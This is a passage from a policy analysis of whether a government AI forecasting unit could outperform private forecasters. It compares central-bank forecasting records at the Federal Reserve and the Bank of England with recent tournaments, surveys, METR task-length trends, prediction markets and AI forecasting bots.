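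Guisinger, McCracken and Owyang (2022), in *Reconsidering the Fed's Inflation Forecasting Advantage*, tried to measure how much this mattered by comparing Greenbooks up to 2016 with Blue Chip. Before 1994, when the Federal Reserve said little about its plans, the staff's inflation forecasts encompassed Blue Chip's at horizons of one to five quarters. From 1994 on, when it began to say more, they did not do so at any horizon.

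Guisinger and colleagues then removed what only the staff could know by replacing each staff forecast with the part they could predict from Blue Chip's forecasts of inflation, short-term interest rates, unemployment and growth. Private forecasters had produced all of these, so the replacement could not contain the committee's secret plans. For the years before 1994, the new version passed the encompassing test at only two of eight horizons, and they concluded that much of the lead disappears once both sides have the same information.

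The weights in their results changed less than this conclusion suggests. Two quarters ahead, the staff's forecast had a weight of 1.11 and Blue Chip's had −0.28 in the original test, compared with 1.20 and −0.45 after the replacement. Blue Chip's forecast added nothing positive in either case. The test failed because it has a strict requirement that the weights be exactly 1 and 0 together. Guisinger and colleagues also acknowledge that the replacement removes every kind of private information, so it cannot show that interest-rate plans were what mattered.

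A more direct test used the prices of Eurodollar futures, contracts for betting on short-term interest rates, to work out when the market had correctly predicted the path of rates. At horizons of two to four quarters, the staff's forecasts encompassed Blue Chip's when only the staff had the path right, but not when both or neither did. This fits the explanation that the staff's lead came from knowing secret plans. But four quarters ahead, the staff's weight was 0.54 when only they knew the path and 0.61 when the two sides were equally informed, and Blue Chip's was about 0.1 in both cases. There were 42 forecasts in the first case and 160 in the second, and a smaller sample makes this test easier to pass. Sample size may therefore account for as much of the contrast as secret plans do.

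Their third and most useful estimate is how much smaller Blue Chip's inflation errors would have been if its interest rate errors had been as small as the staff's. This accounted for 20 to 30 percent of the difference in mean squared error. If the same share applies to the 39 percent lead that D'Agostino and Whelan's figures show for 1974 to 1991, knowing the interest rate path accounts for roughly 8 to 12 percentage points of it. The two studies used different surveys and years, so this is only a rough guide, but it leaves most of the lead unexplained.

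Hubert doubts that knowing the path of interest rates is a separate advantage. The committee sets rates partly in response to the staff's forecasts, so staff who forecast inflation well will also tend to know where rates are going. Monetary policy also works slowly. If a change in rates takes a year or more to affect inflation, knowing the next two decisions shouldn't greatly improve a forecast for six months ahead.

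An AI unit might know in advance about export controls, government purchases, or rules on releasing models. None of these gives a government the kind of control over AI that interest rates give a central bank over inflation, which the bank can largely choose over a few years. No government could choose how capable the best models will be in 2029, because that depends mostly on how much companies invest and what their researchers discover.

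The exception is when the public gets access to a model. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every three months, a rule that delayed the public release of every new model by three months would halve the length of task that public models could complete at any given time. An official who knew that such a rule was coming would have a large advantage in forecasting public models, but none in forecasting what companies were using internally.

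Export controls on advanced chips fall somewhere in between. Tighter controls could slow foreign developers, who need computing power, but developers would keep the chips they already have and the effect would take time to appear. A unit that knew about new controls a few months early might forecast better than outsiders how much computing power Chinese companies will have in two years. It would probably gain less in forecasting how good their models will be, because researchers also find ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Government purchases probably affect progress least of the three, because most of the leading companies' customers are private.

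The knowledge would also have to reach the forecasters. Federal Reserve staff write for the committee that sets the interest rate, and begin each round of forecasts by choosing a path for that rate. In Washington, several agencies and Congress make AI policy, and a unit inside one of them would often learn of the others' plans from the news. If it learned of a secret plan, it could not safely publish a forecast that reflected it. For example, if it sharply cut its forecast of Chinese computing power, Chinese companies would know to buy chips quickly. The Federal Reserve avoids this problem by keeping its staff forecasts confidential for about five years.

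### Better models or better judgement

Romer and Romer thought that the staff's lead came from the resources the Federal Reserve devotes to forecasting. According to Hubert, Sims took a similar view, that the staff made better use of "the same collection of aggregate time series available to all". (Guisinger and colleagues cite the same paper by Sims for the interest-rate explanation, so he seems to have left both possibilities open.)

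Faust and Wright's results for inflation support the idea that the staff added something beyond access to a lot of data. Mechanical methods that used a very large data set did better than simple rules based on past inflation, and the staff did better still. The staff's advantage could have come from judgement, or from information that was not in the data set.

Hubert tried to separate these two possibilities. He split each forecast into a part that all forecasters share, which reflects whatever is predictable about inflation, and a part specific to the forecaster. He assumed that a better model of the economy would improve the shared part, and that better information about coming events would reduce the forecaster-specific errors. One quarter ahead, the variance of those errors on his standardised scale was nearly the same for the staff (0.04) and the survey (0.05). A year ahead, it was 0.01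 for the staff and 0.08 for the survey. He concluded that the staff's lead came from better information.

That conclusion depends on his assumption, which he admits is open to argument. Forecasters with better judgement would also make fewer mistakes that nobody else makes, which would produce the same figures. His evidence makes information the more likely source of the staff's lead, but it does not rule out skill. Guisinger and colleagues' results also favour information, but they have part of the same weakness, because their first test removed any private insight along with any private facts.

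In any case, an AI unit could not count on superior resources. The hundred or so people who prepare the Federal Reserve Board's forecast probably outnumber the forecasters at any private firm in the surveys. AI companies, by contrast, have far more researchers, computing power and money than any government unit. The $13.7 million a year that IFP budgets for monitoring and testing would pay for roughly 39 technical employees at about $350,000 each.

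IFP accepts that industry already excels at testing models' general abilities, and wants CAISI to put most of its effort elsewhere. IFP expects the tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers to come partly from agencies with expertise in those weapons, such as the Department of Energy. Companies mostly lack this expertise. A company can measure how well its model answers nuclear physics questions, but a government scientist with access to classified designs can judge whether the answers would bring anyone closer to a bomb.

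IFP's plan also assumes that such tests could run for many years without major updates. That seems optimistic for software skills. If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every three months, it grows sixteenfold in a year, and a test that every model fails in January may distinguish poorly between them by December. Tests of weapons knowledge might last longer, because building a bomb does not get harder as models improve. But once the best models pass one, it cannot help a unit predict what they will do next.

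## How well private forecasters and markets have predicted AI

Officials can already read AI forecasts from expert panels, online crowds and traders, mostly for free, and a government unit would have to improve on them. Researchers can now score many of these forecasts because the dates they were made for have passed. Most forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, but a few groups came close and some overestimated it.

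### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which now runs the LEAP panel, held a forecasting tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons, and the rest were superforecasters, people who had been among the most accurate in earlier tournaments. They last updated their forecasts at the end of October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

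By 2025 the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. Four of the 38 were about hard tests for AI. The table shows the probability that each group had given to the result AI achieved, using figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Test | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
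| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

When these forecasts are scored as yes-or-no events, the superforecasters have a Brier score of 0.82 and the experts 0.58. Lower is better, and answering 50 percent every time would score 0.25. But the same rapid improvement in language models produced all four results, so it may be fairer to count them as one big mistake than as four.

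By contrast, the same participants overestimated progress in green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove at least thirty times as much as they did. So the participants were not simply pessimistic about new technology.

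Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than two mechanical rules: predicting no change, and extending the current trend. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it did not beat the trend rule either. The organisers point out that many questions favoured the rules because they concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether trend lines beat judgement in forecasting AI.

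The organisers also found no relationship between forecasters' accuracy and their views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Officials therefore cannot use accuracy in predicting benchmark scores to decide whose warnings about 2100 to believe.

### The surveys of 2025 and 2026

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 people answered. Most were early in their careers and followed AI closely. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The table uses the scores in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

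| Question for the end of 2025 | At time of survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
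| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These are good forecasts of benchmark scores, apart from Cybench. Some forecasters had expected companies not to disclose high hacking scores for fear of attracting scrutiny. The forecasters did worse on real-world events. Their revenue forecasts were too low partly because the questionnaire gave an out-of-date starting figure. The true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that, which was at the high end of what forecasters expected, gives only $19.2 billion.

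The forecasters also gave a 60 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of how dangerous its models were for cyberattacks, 65 percent for models acting on their own, and 30 percent for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent each time. The worst forecast was on weapons, the subject that would worry a security official most. Many forecasters had doubted that a model could give useful help to people with only basic training.

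LEAP's panel has been further off. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours, panellists predicted the longest software task that any model would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, so most of the progress that the panel expected in eight months had come in under three weeks.

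In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd 2026). He had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32 percent by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel predicted, but AI systems reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most panellists thought people would use AI for 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7 percent. The panel correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment.

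Forecasters made their worst mistakes about mathematics. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven problems, each with a million-dollar prize for its solution. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an unsolved problem of that kind, and Todd gives their median answer as about 2054. A year later, the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). An OpenAI system appears to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

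A forecast of 60 percent for something that then happens does not look bad. But if the chance had been the same every year, 60 percent over 15 years works out at

$$1 - 0.4^{1/15} \approx 0.06$$

or 6 percent a year, and the solution seems to have come within about a year of the forecast.

### Whether the errors ran one way

These examples make the lean towards caution look worse than it is. A question with a distant deadline can be settled early only if the event happens early. Suppose a panel gives ten developments a 50 percent chance each by 2040 and is perfectly calibrated. If one of them happens in 2026, it is the only one that can be scored that year, and it makes the panel look too cautious. The developments that don't happen, which would make the panel look too optimistic, can't be scored until 2040.

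Questions with a fixed near date avoid this problem, and their results are more mixed. The 2022 tournament's benchmark forecasts were far too low. In AI Digest's survey, outcomes were clearly above the forecast on three of the seven questions in the table, clearly below on two and almost equal on the other two.

Some forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it did. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the numbers in their own scenario and found that progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75 percent. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a range of 70 to 90 percent. At 75 percent, something they expected within 12 months would take 16. Revenue was again an exception, as OpenAI's was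 slightly ahead of the scenario at the end of 2025.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that prominent forecasters moved their expected dates for artificial general intelligence earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026. If they had moved the dates earlier every year, readers could have anticipated the next revision, and the forecasts would have been inefficient in the economists' sense. The 2025 reversal makes it harder to argue that they were inefficient.

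Supporters and critics of a government forecasting unit disagree about whether insiders forecast better. Todd found that AI experts did better than superforecasters but still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. He says a reader who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. This fits the idea that people inside the companies know more. But company leaders also gain from sounding optimistic, and when progress is fast, anyone who always guesses high will score well. Forecasts for a year in which AI disappointed would help show whether the leaders know more or are just promoting their companies.

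### Extending the trend line

METR tracks the length of software tasks that the best models complete about half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) reported that this length had doubled about every seven months over six years. In METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

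In March 2025, the best model could complete tasks of about an hour, and the best public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours. The table shows the task lengths forecasters would have predicted for November 2026, 20 months after March 2025, if they had started from one hour and assumed a steady pace.

| Assumed doubling time | Prediction for November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 hours |
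| 5 months | 16 hours |
| 4 months | 32 hours |
| 3 months | 102 hours |

The forecast based on the seven-month doubling trend was nearly four times too low, even though the trend drew on six years of data. METR had noted in its 2025 report that the pace since 2024 might be one doubling every three to five months, but it had only six data points for this, according to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The faster pace implied a figure between 16 and 102 hours, a wide range that did include the true figure. The comparison is also rough because METR has since changed its set of tasks.

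A forecast that extends a trend can depend heavily on where the trend starts, as Atkeson and Ohanian's choice of 1984 for inflation shows. LEAP's panellists seem to have started too early. For task length to grow from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to the 3.4 hours the experts forecast for December, it must double about every seven months, which is METR's old estimate. Todd says he made a similar mistake in 2025, when many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one.

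Giving more weight to the latest news can also make forecasts worse. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted that the length of tasks AI can complete half the time would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. The record was then about five hours. Within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra raised her guess to more than 100 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). With a month left in the year, the figure is 27 hours. METR's new tasks are harder, which may lower the figure, but so far her January forecast looks better than her revised one.

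The LessWrong post predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, as companies could no longer raise the share of their computing power spent on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It has not slowed yet, and doubling every 3.6 months still means growing tenfold in a year.

METR's measure is also less precise than its trend line suggests. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and that the rest relied on estimates. METR's 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the task lengths wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either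 direction. The measure is therefore better for judging how fast AI is improving than what it can do today.

A more serious objection is that the tasks are unlike real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of METR's measure, based on models' scores on other benchmarks, with data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated task length was 33 times that in OpenAI's data and 41 times that in Google's. At METR's current doubling rate, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months, but Naam found that the gap was growing. Models also did poorly in METR's own tests of work that is hard to check. When METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

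Outsiders are also finding it harder to see why the pace of AI progress changes. METR had unusual access to Anthropic this autumn and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR thinks AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the speed-up. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Other forecasters therefore can't check METR's conclusion against that evidence, but a government unit with the same access could.

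### What prediction markets can price

In theory, a market price should be hard to improve on. That argument rests mostly on how such markets work, because nobody seems to have scored prices on AI questions as thoroughly as the Forecasting Research Institute scored its tournament.

Prediction markets work best for questions that many people follow and that a published number will soon settle. The exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket, for example, have offered contracts on which company's model will top a public ranking at the end of the month, a question few officials need answered.

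On distant questions, the cost of tying up money distorts the price as well as discouraging trade. Suppose a contract pays a dollar if some event happens by the end of 2035, nine years from now, and a trader could earn 4 percent a year elsewhere. A dollar in nine years is worth about 70 cents today. A trader who thinks the event has probability $q$ will buy "yes" only below $0.70q$, and will buy "no" only if "yes" costs more than $1 - 0.70(1-q)$. Between those two prices, the trader has no reason to do anything:

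$$0.70\,q \;\le\; \text{price} \;\le\; 1 - 0.70\,(1-q)$$

If everyone agrees that an event has a 50 percent chance, the market price can be anywhere between 35 and 65 cents. If they agree on 5 percent, it can be anywhere between about 4 and 33 cents, so an official who reads the price as a probability could mistake a remote danger for a one-in-three risk. With one year to go, the price for the 5 percent event has to be between 5 and 9 cents. An exchange can narrow the range by paying interest on the money traders have tied up.

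Thin trading also means that a market's price will seldom reflect a company's secrets. Suppose an engineer knows that an unreleased model has passed a test for a dangerous capability, and a contract that would pay $1 on that news costs 30 cents. If other traders will sell only $2,000 worth before the price reaches 50 cents, the engineer can buy about 5,000 contracts and make $3,000. For someone earning several hundred thousand dollars a year, that is not worth the risk of being fired.

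Vague questions cause problems in both markets and surveys. AI Digest had to cancel its question about OpenAI's rating for persuasion because OpenAI dropped the category. LEAP's question about when artificial general intelligence will arrive depends on when more than half of the panel agrees that it has, so forecasters are partly predicting their colleagues' opinions. One question in the 2022 tournament was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that such a system existed. LEAP's organisers also had to correct their first report after confusion over a question of this type, according to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. In a real-money market, traders would also be betting on how the judge would interpret the wording.

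Share prices avoid the problem of thin trading, and investors can now buy shares in Anthropic, which recently went public. But a share price reflects investors' guesses about profits, competition, regulation and interest rates over many years, so an official cannot use it to work out the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon.

### What economists disagree about

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes in full the survey from which Cecchetti and Schoenholtz took their scenarios. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public answered the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title (2026). The economists' median forecast for growth was 2.5 percent a year, about half a point above most official and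 private forecasts.

Each economist gave low, middle and high growth forecasts, once overall and once assuming rapid progress. Karger and colleagues fitted a curve to each set of answers and worked out what the economist must expect if progress is slow or moderate. They then pooled all the curves and divided the total spread for 2030 into four parts.

| Source of the spread in growth forecasts for 2030 | Share |
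|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth, given AI's capabilities | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth, given AI's capabilities | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about AI's capabilities | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about AI's capabilities | 0.3% |

The last figure is tiny because most of the economists gave rapid progress a fairly low probability, and they expected it to add only about one percentage point to growth. The contribution of disagreement about capabilities is roughly the variance of those probabilities times the square of the extra growth. The published shares imply that the probabilities have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, so the contribution is about $0.084^2 \times 0.97^2 \approx 0.007$, compared with a total variance of about 2.2. Even if half the economists had been certain of rapid progress and the other half certain that it would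 not happen, this disagreement would have accounted for less than a tenth of the total variance.

The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025, that people disagree about AI rather than its economic effects. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios are broad, so two people who both assume "rapid" progress may be imagining different AI systems. Their calculation counts that difference as disagreement about economic effects. They also excluded 11 to 21 percent of the economists' answers, depending on the question, because the numbers contradicted each other.

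The study also measures only disagreement, and economists who agree can still be wrong. Forecasters have often underestimated AI, so the 14 percent chance that the economists gave to rapid progress may be too low. Their median growth forecast for 2030 rises from 2.5 to 3.3 percent under rapid progress, which is a large difference for a central bank. A unit that convinced all of them that rapid progress was coming would therefore raise their forecasts, though it would hardly narrow the spread. Some evidence suggests the increase would be small, however. LEAP panellists surveyed in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability than this study's participants did, but their economic forecasts were much the same.

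A unit that advises on the economy has reason to focus on AI's effects, because outsiders already predict benchmark scores fairly well, and economists would still disagree about growth if they knew the scores in advance. Economists need better evidence on how quickly firms adopt AI, what happens to the workers, and how much output rises. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters do worse on real-world effects partly because they have less good data to extrapolate from. Governments are well placed to collect that data. For example, the median economist in Karger and colleagues' study expects people to use generative AI in 8 percent of working hours in 2030 if progress is slow and 24 percent if it is rapid, so forecasters would learn a lot from a reliable official series on this share. A unit that advises on security still has more reason to forecast capabilities.

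### AI systems as forecasters

In autumn 2025 the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would match the best human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one to two years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. Cowen's prediction already looks more accurate.

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The questions cover many subjects besides AI. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' score against the professionals for each round, where zero means that the two teams did equally well.

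| Round | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap could easily be chance, since Wilson's figures imply a margin of error of about six points either way. The bots may be slightly better than the professionals or still clearly worse, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. But the change since mid-2025 is large, and it was measured on questions whose answers nobody knew at the time. That makes it stronger evidence than earlier claims that AI had caught up, many of which came from testing models on past events. *AI forecasting in 2026* explains that such tests are weak because the model may have already read information about the outcome.

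Good forecasts will now cost much less, because a bot can answer thousands of questions and update its answers every day, while a professional team can answer only so many. This weakens the case for a government unit that would mainly produce probabilities from public information, since any department could buy those. However, the unit would no longer need to outbid AI companies for a hundred skilled forecasters, because it could run the same bots as everyone else.

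Running the unit's bots on the same public information as outsiders' bots would add little, because bots that have read the same text are likely to make the same mistakes, as the Federal Reserve's staff and Blue Chip mostly did. Adding more bots did not help on Metaculus either, where a team of all 274 scored 12 points below the professionals, far worse than the best ten. The unit would do better to give its bots information that outsiders' bots lack, such as the results of tests on unreleased models, and to keep a second set running on public information alone. Comparing the two sets of forecasts with the outcomes would show how much the private information helped.

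## Official forecast errors that lasted for years

Most outside forecasters have underestimated AI, and a government unit with more staff could make the same mistake for years. Even central banks with plenty of economists and data have made long runs of one-sided errors. The Bank of England's forecasts of prices and wages were too low after 2021, and the Federal Reserve's staff misjudged the American economy's spare capacity in the same direction for twelve years.

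### The Bank of England after 2021

In August 2021 the Bank of England forecast that UK inflation would peak at 4 percent at the end of that year and be back near the 2 percent target by the end of 2023. Inflation reached 10.8 percent in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 points above the forecast for that quarter. These figures come from the Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), which scores ten years of the Bank's forecasts.

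*Learning from forecast errors*, a technical paper by the Bank's staff on the methods behind that evaluation, lists the forecasts that followed. All figures in the table are inflation rates in percent.

| Forecast made in | Forecast for the end of 2022 (outcome 10.8) | Forecast for two years ahead | Outcome two years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| February 2022 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
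| May 2022 | 10.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| August 2022 | 13.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| November 2022 | 10.9 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

The forecast for the end of 2022 nearly quadrupled in nine months, but the two-year forecast hardly moved, although inflation doubled from 5 to 10 percent over the same period. A central bank has good reason to expect inflation to return to its target, since it intends to raise interest rates until that happens. But forecasts that are always about 2 percent will be too low whenever inflation persists. *Forecast accuracy and efficiency at the Bank of England* (Kanngiesser and Willems, 2024) adds that the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) may have been unwilling to publish a forecast far from the target, for fear of unsettling the public's expectations.

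Across all the Bank's forecasts since August 2021, inflation two years ahead was nearly 2 percentage points higher than predicted, and wage growth was nearly 3 points higher. From 2015 to 2019, before the pandemic, wage growth two years ahead was on average 0.8 points lower than forecast.

### What energy prices explain

The Bank's defence is that nobody could have predicted what happened to energy prices. Alan Taylor (2026), a member of the MPC, said in his speech *Central reservations* that the Bank, "like the market, and like everyone else, did not know". The Bank uses the prices traders pay for future delivery of gas rather than making its own forecast, and in August 2021 those prices were 77 percent below what gas cost a year later.

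The Bank of England divides the 8.2-point error roughly as follows. The last row is what remains after subtracting the others.

| Cause | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Energy prices | About 4 |
| Higher world export prices, with their usual effect on UK prices | Almost 1 |
| Extra effect of those export prices, because firms passed them on faster and more fully than usual | About 2 |
| Everything else, less the effect of unexpectedly high interest rates | About 1 |

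The first row is less reliable than it looks because Bank staff calculated it with a model whose treatment of energy they had improved after the event. It is a better estimate of the effect of energy prices than of what the Bank would have forecast in 2021 if it had known gas prices.

Private forecasters missed the inflation surge too. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) compared the Bank's year-ahead inflation forecasts with the average of a large private panel. For outcomes between the spring of 2021 and the autumn of 2023, the root mean squared error was 4.60 points for the Bank and 4.67 for the panel. Among five other central banks, the error ranged from 3.07 in Canada to 5.01 in Sweden, though they did not all face the same rise in gas prices.

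This means that the Bank's forecasts were no worse than its competitors', but also that they added almost no information to the private ones. From 2015 to 2023, the correlation between the two sets of errors was 0.97. Averaging two equally accurate forecasts whose errors are that closely correlated reduces the mean squared error by only 1.5 percent.

A forecast error can be avoidable even if every central bank makes it. Bernanke thinks global shocks were the main cause of the errors, but that if poor methods or analysis contributed, the whole central banking community shared them.

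Energy explains the two-year errors much less well. Wholesale energy prices fell further than the Bank had assumed in its forecasts from November 2021 to August 2022, so inflation two years later should have been lower than forecast. The May and August 2022 forecasts, which look perfect in the table, were probably right because two errors cancelled out. The Bank's staff think that workers who had lost purchasing power won higher pay, and firms then raised prices to cover it. In one model, this added nearly 1 percentage point to inflation in late 2023. At two and three years ahead, private forecasters again did no better than the Bank.

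### Old software and stale adjustments

The Bank's governing body had asked Bernanke in 2023 to review how the Bank made its forecasts. He interviewed about 60 people and small groups and watched the staff prepare a forecast. He praised the economists but said the most serious problems were in their tools.

Bernanke described how competent staff can keep repeating a mistake. Simple jobs, such as finding a data series or drawing a chart, took several steps because the software was badly out of date. Staff often had to copy the output of one model into the next by hand. Each quarterly forecast took about six weeks, which left them little time to test the models or re-estimate them with new data. When a model produced an implausible result, staff and committee members adjusted it by judgement. The forecast then looked reasonable, so nobody had to repair the model. The next forecast started from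 the previous one, with small changes for the latest news, so it kept the old adjustments. Bernanke warned that such judgements can "paper over problems with the models" and delay the discovery that the economy has changed.

He described this as a risk and did not show that it caused the errors of 2022. It seems to explain little of the peak, since private forecasters that had never used the Bank's software made almost the same mistakes.

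Later tests give his account some support for other variables. If forecasters react to news too slowly, successive revisions to a forecast will tend to go in the same direction. The Bank of England found this pattern in its GDP and unemployment forecasts from 2015 to 2025, but no clear sign of it in its inflation or wage forecasts. For unemployment, the pattern was stronger in the Bank's forecasts than in those from two mechanical rules that its staff tested on the same data.

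Taylor gives a more recent example. Between February 2025 and February 2026 the Bank's errors ran in the opposite direction, with inflation lower than forecast and unemployment higher. He blames the interest rate path the Bank took from financial markets, which he considers too high. Rates that high should have pushed inflation below the 2 percent target, so the forecasts in effect assumed that spending would recover enough to keep inflation at the target. The recovery did not come, and the error accumulated because each forecast started from the last.

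Judgement also helped at times. In 2023 and 2024 the MPC raised its inflation forecasts by hand to allow for stubborn wage and price rises, which reduced its errors. Bernanke was worried about the adjustments that nobody later checked.

High turnover makes it harder to review past forecasts. In Bernanke's survey of Bank of England staff, respondents had spent an average of about three years in their current roles, and many thought the way to get promoted was to change jobs. At the Federal Reserve, senior forecasters often have decades of experience in one subject. An AI unit staffed through short tours of duty, as the America First Policy Institute proposes, would regularly lose the people who remembered the reasons for past adjustments.

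### The effect of wages on prices

Kanngiesser and Willems, who both work at the Bank, looked for a fault in the forecasts that averages would not reveal. They asked whether the Bank's own wage forecasts could have predicted its errors on inflation:

$$e_{t+h} = \alpha + \beta\,\hat{w}_t + u_{t+h}$$

Here $e_{t+h}$ is the error in the inflation forecast made in quarter $t$ for $h$ quarters later, and $\hat{w}_t$ is the Bank's forecast, made at the same time, of near-term real wage growth. This is the efficiency test described earlier, with the wage forecast as the known information. If the forecasters correctly understand how wages affect prices, $\beta$ is zero.

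Suppose each extra point of wage growth adds 0.5 points to inflation two years later, but forecasters assume it adds 0.2. Whenever they correctly predict wage growth 2 points above normal, inflation will turn out 0.6 points higher than they forecast.

In the Bank's forecasts since November 2011, $\beta$ was above zero for inflation two and three years ahead, so the forecasts underestimated the effect of wages on prices. The result hardly changed when Kanngiesser and Willems allowed for energy prices and the exchange rate. They used a method that gives less weight to extreme errors, so the 2022 surge alone should not have produced the result.

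After 2021 the Bank underestimated both wage growth and the effect of wages on prices, and the two errors reinforced each other.

But the finding would have been hard to reach in 2021. When Kanngiesser and Willems looked at forecasts going back to 1997, they found no clear evidence that the forecasts had underrated wages. The forecasts since 2011 gave low unemployment too little weight as a cause of inflation, but over the full period they gave it too much. The economy may have changed, the Bank's staff may have overcorrected an old error, or both.

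### Spare capacity that was not there

The output gap is the difference between what an economy produces and its potential output, the most it could produce without pushing up inflation. When output is below potential, the economy has slack and a central bank can set lower interest rates. Economists can't measure potential output directly, so they estimate it, mostly from past growth, and keep revising the estimate for years.

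In their Money and Banking essay, Cecchetti and Schoenholtz compared officials' original estimates of the output gap with today's estimates for the same quarters. For 1996 to 2020 they mostly used the Federal Reserve staff's figures. Over 111 quarters the average revision was 1.2 percentage points, up or down. In 21 of those quarters, nearly one in five, the original estimate had the wrong sign, so officials saw slack when the economy was running above its potential, or the reverse.

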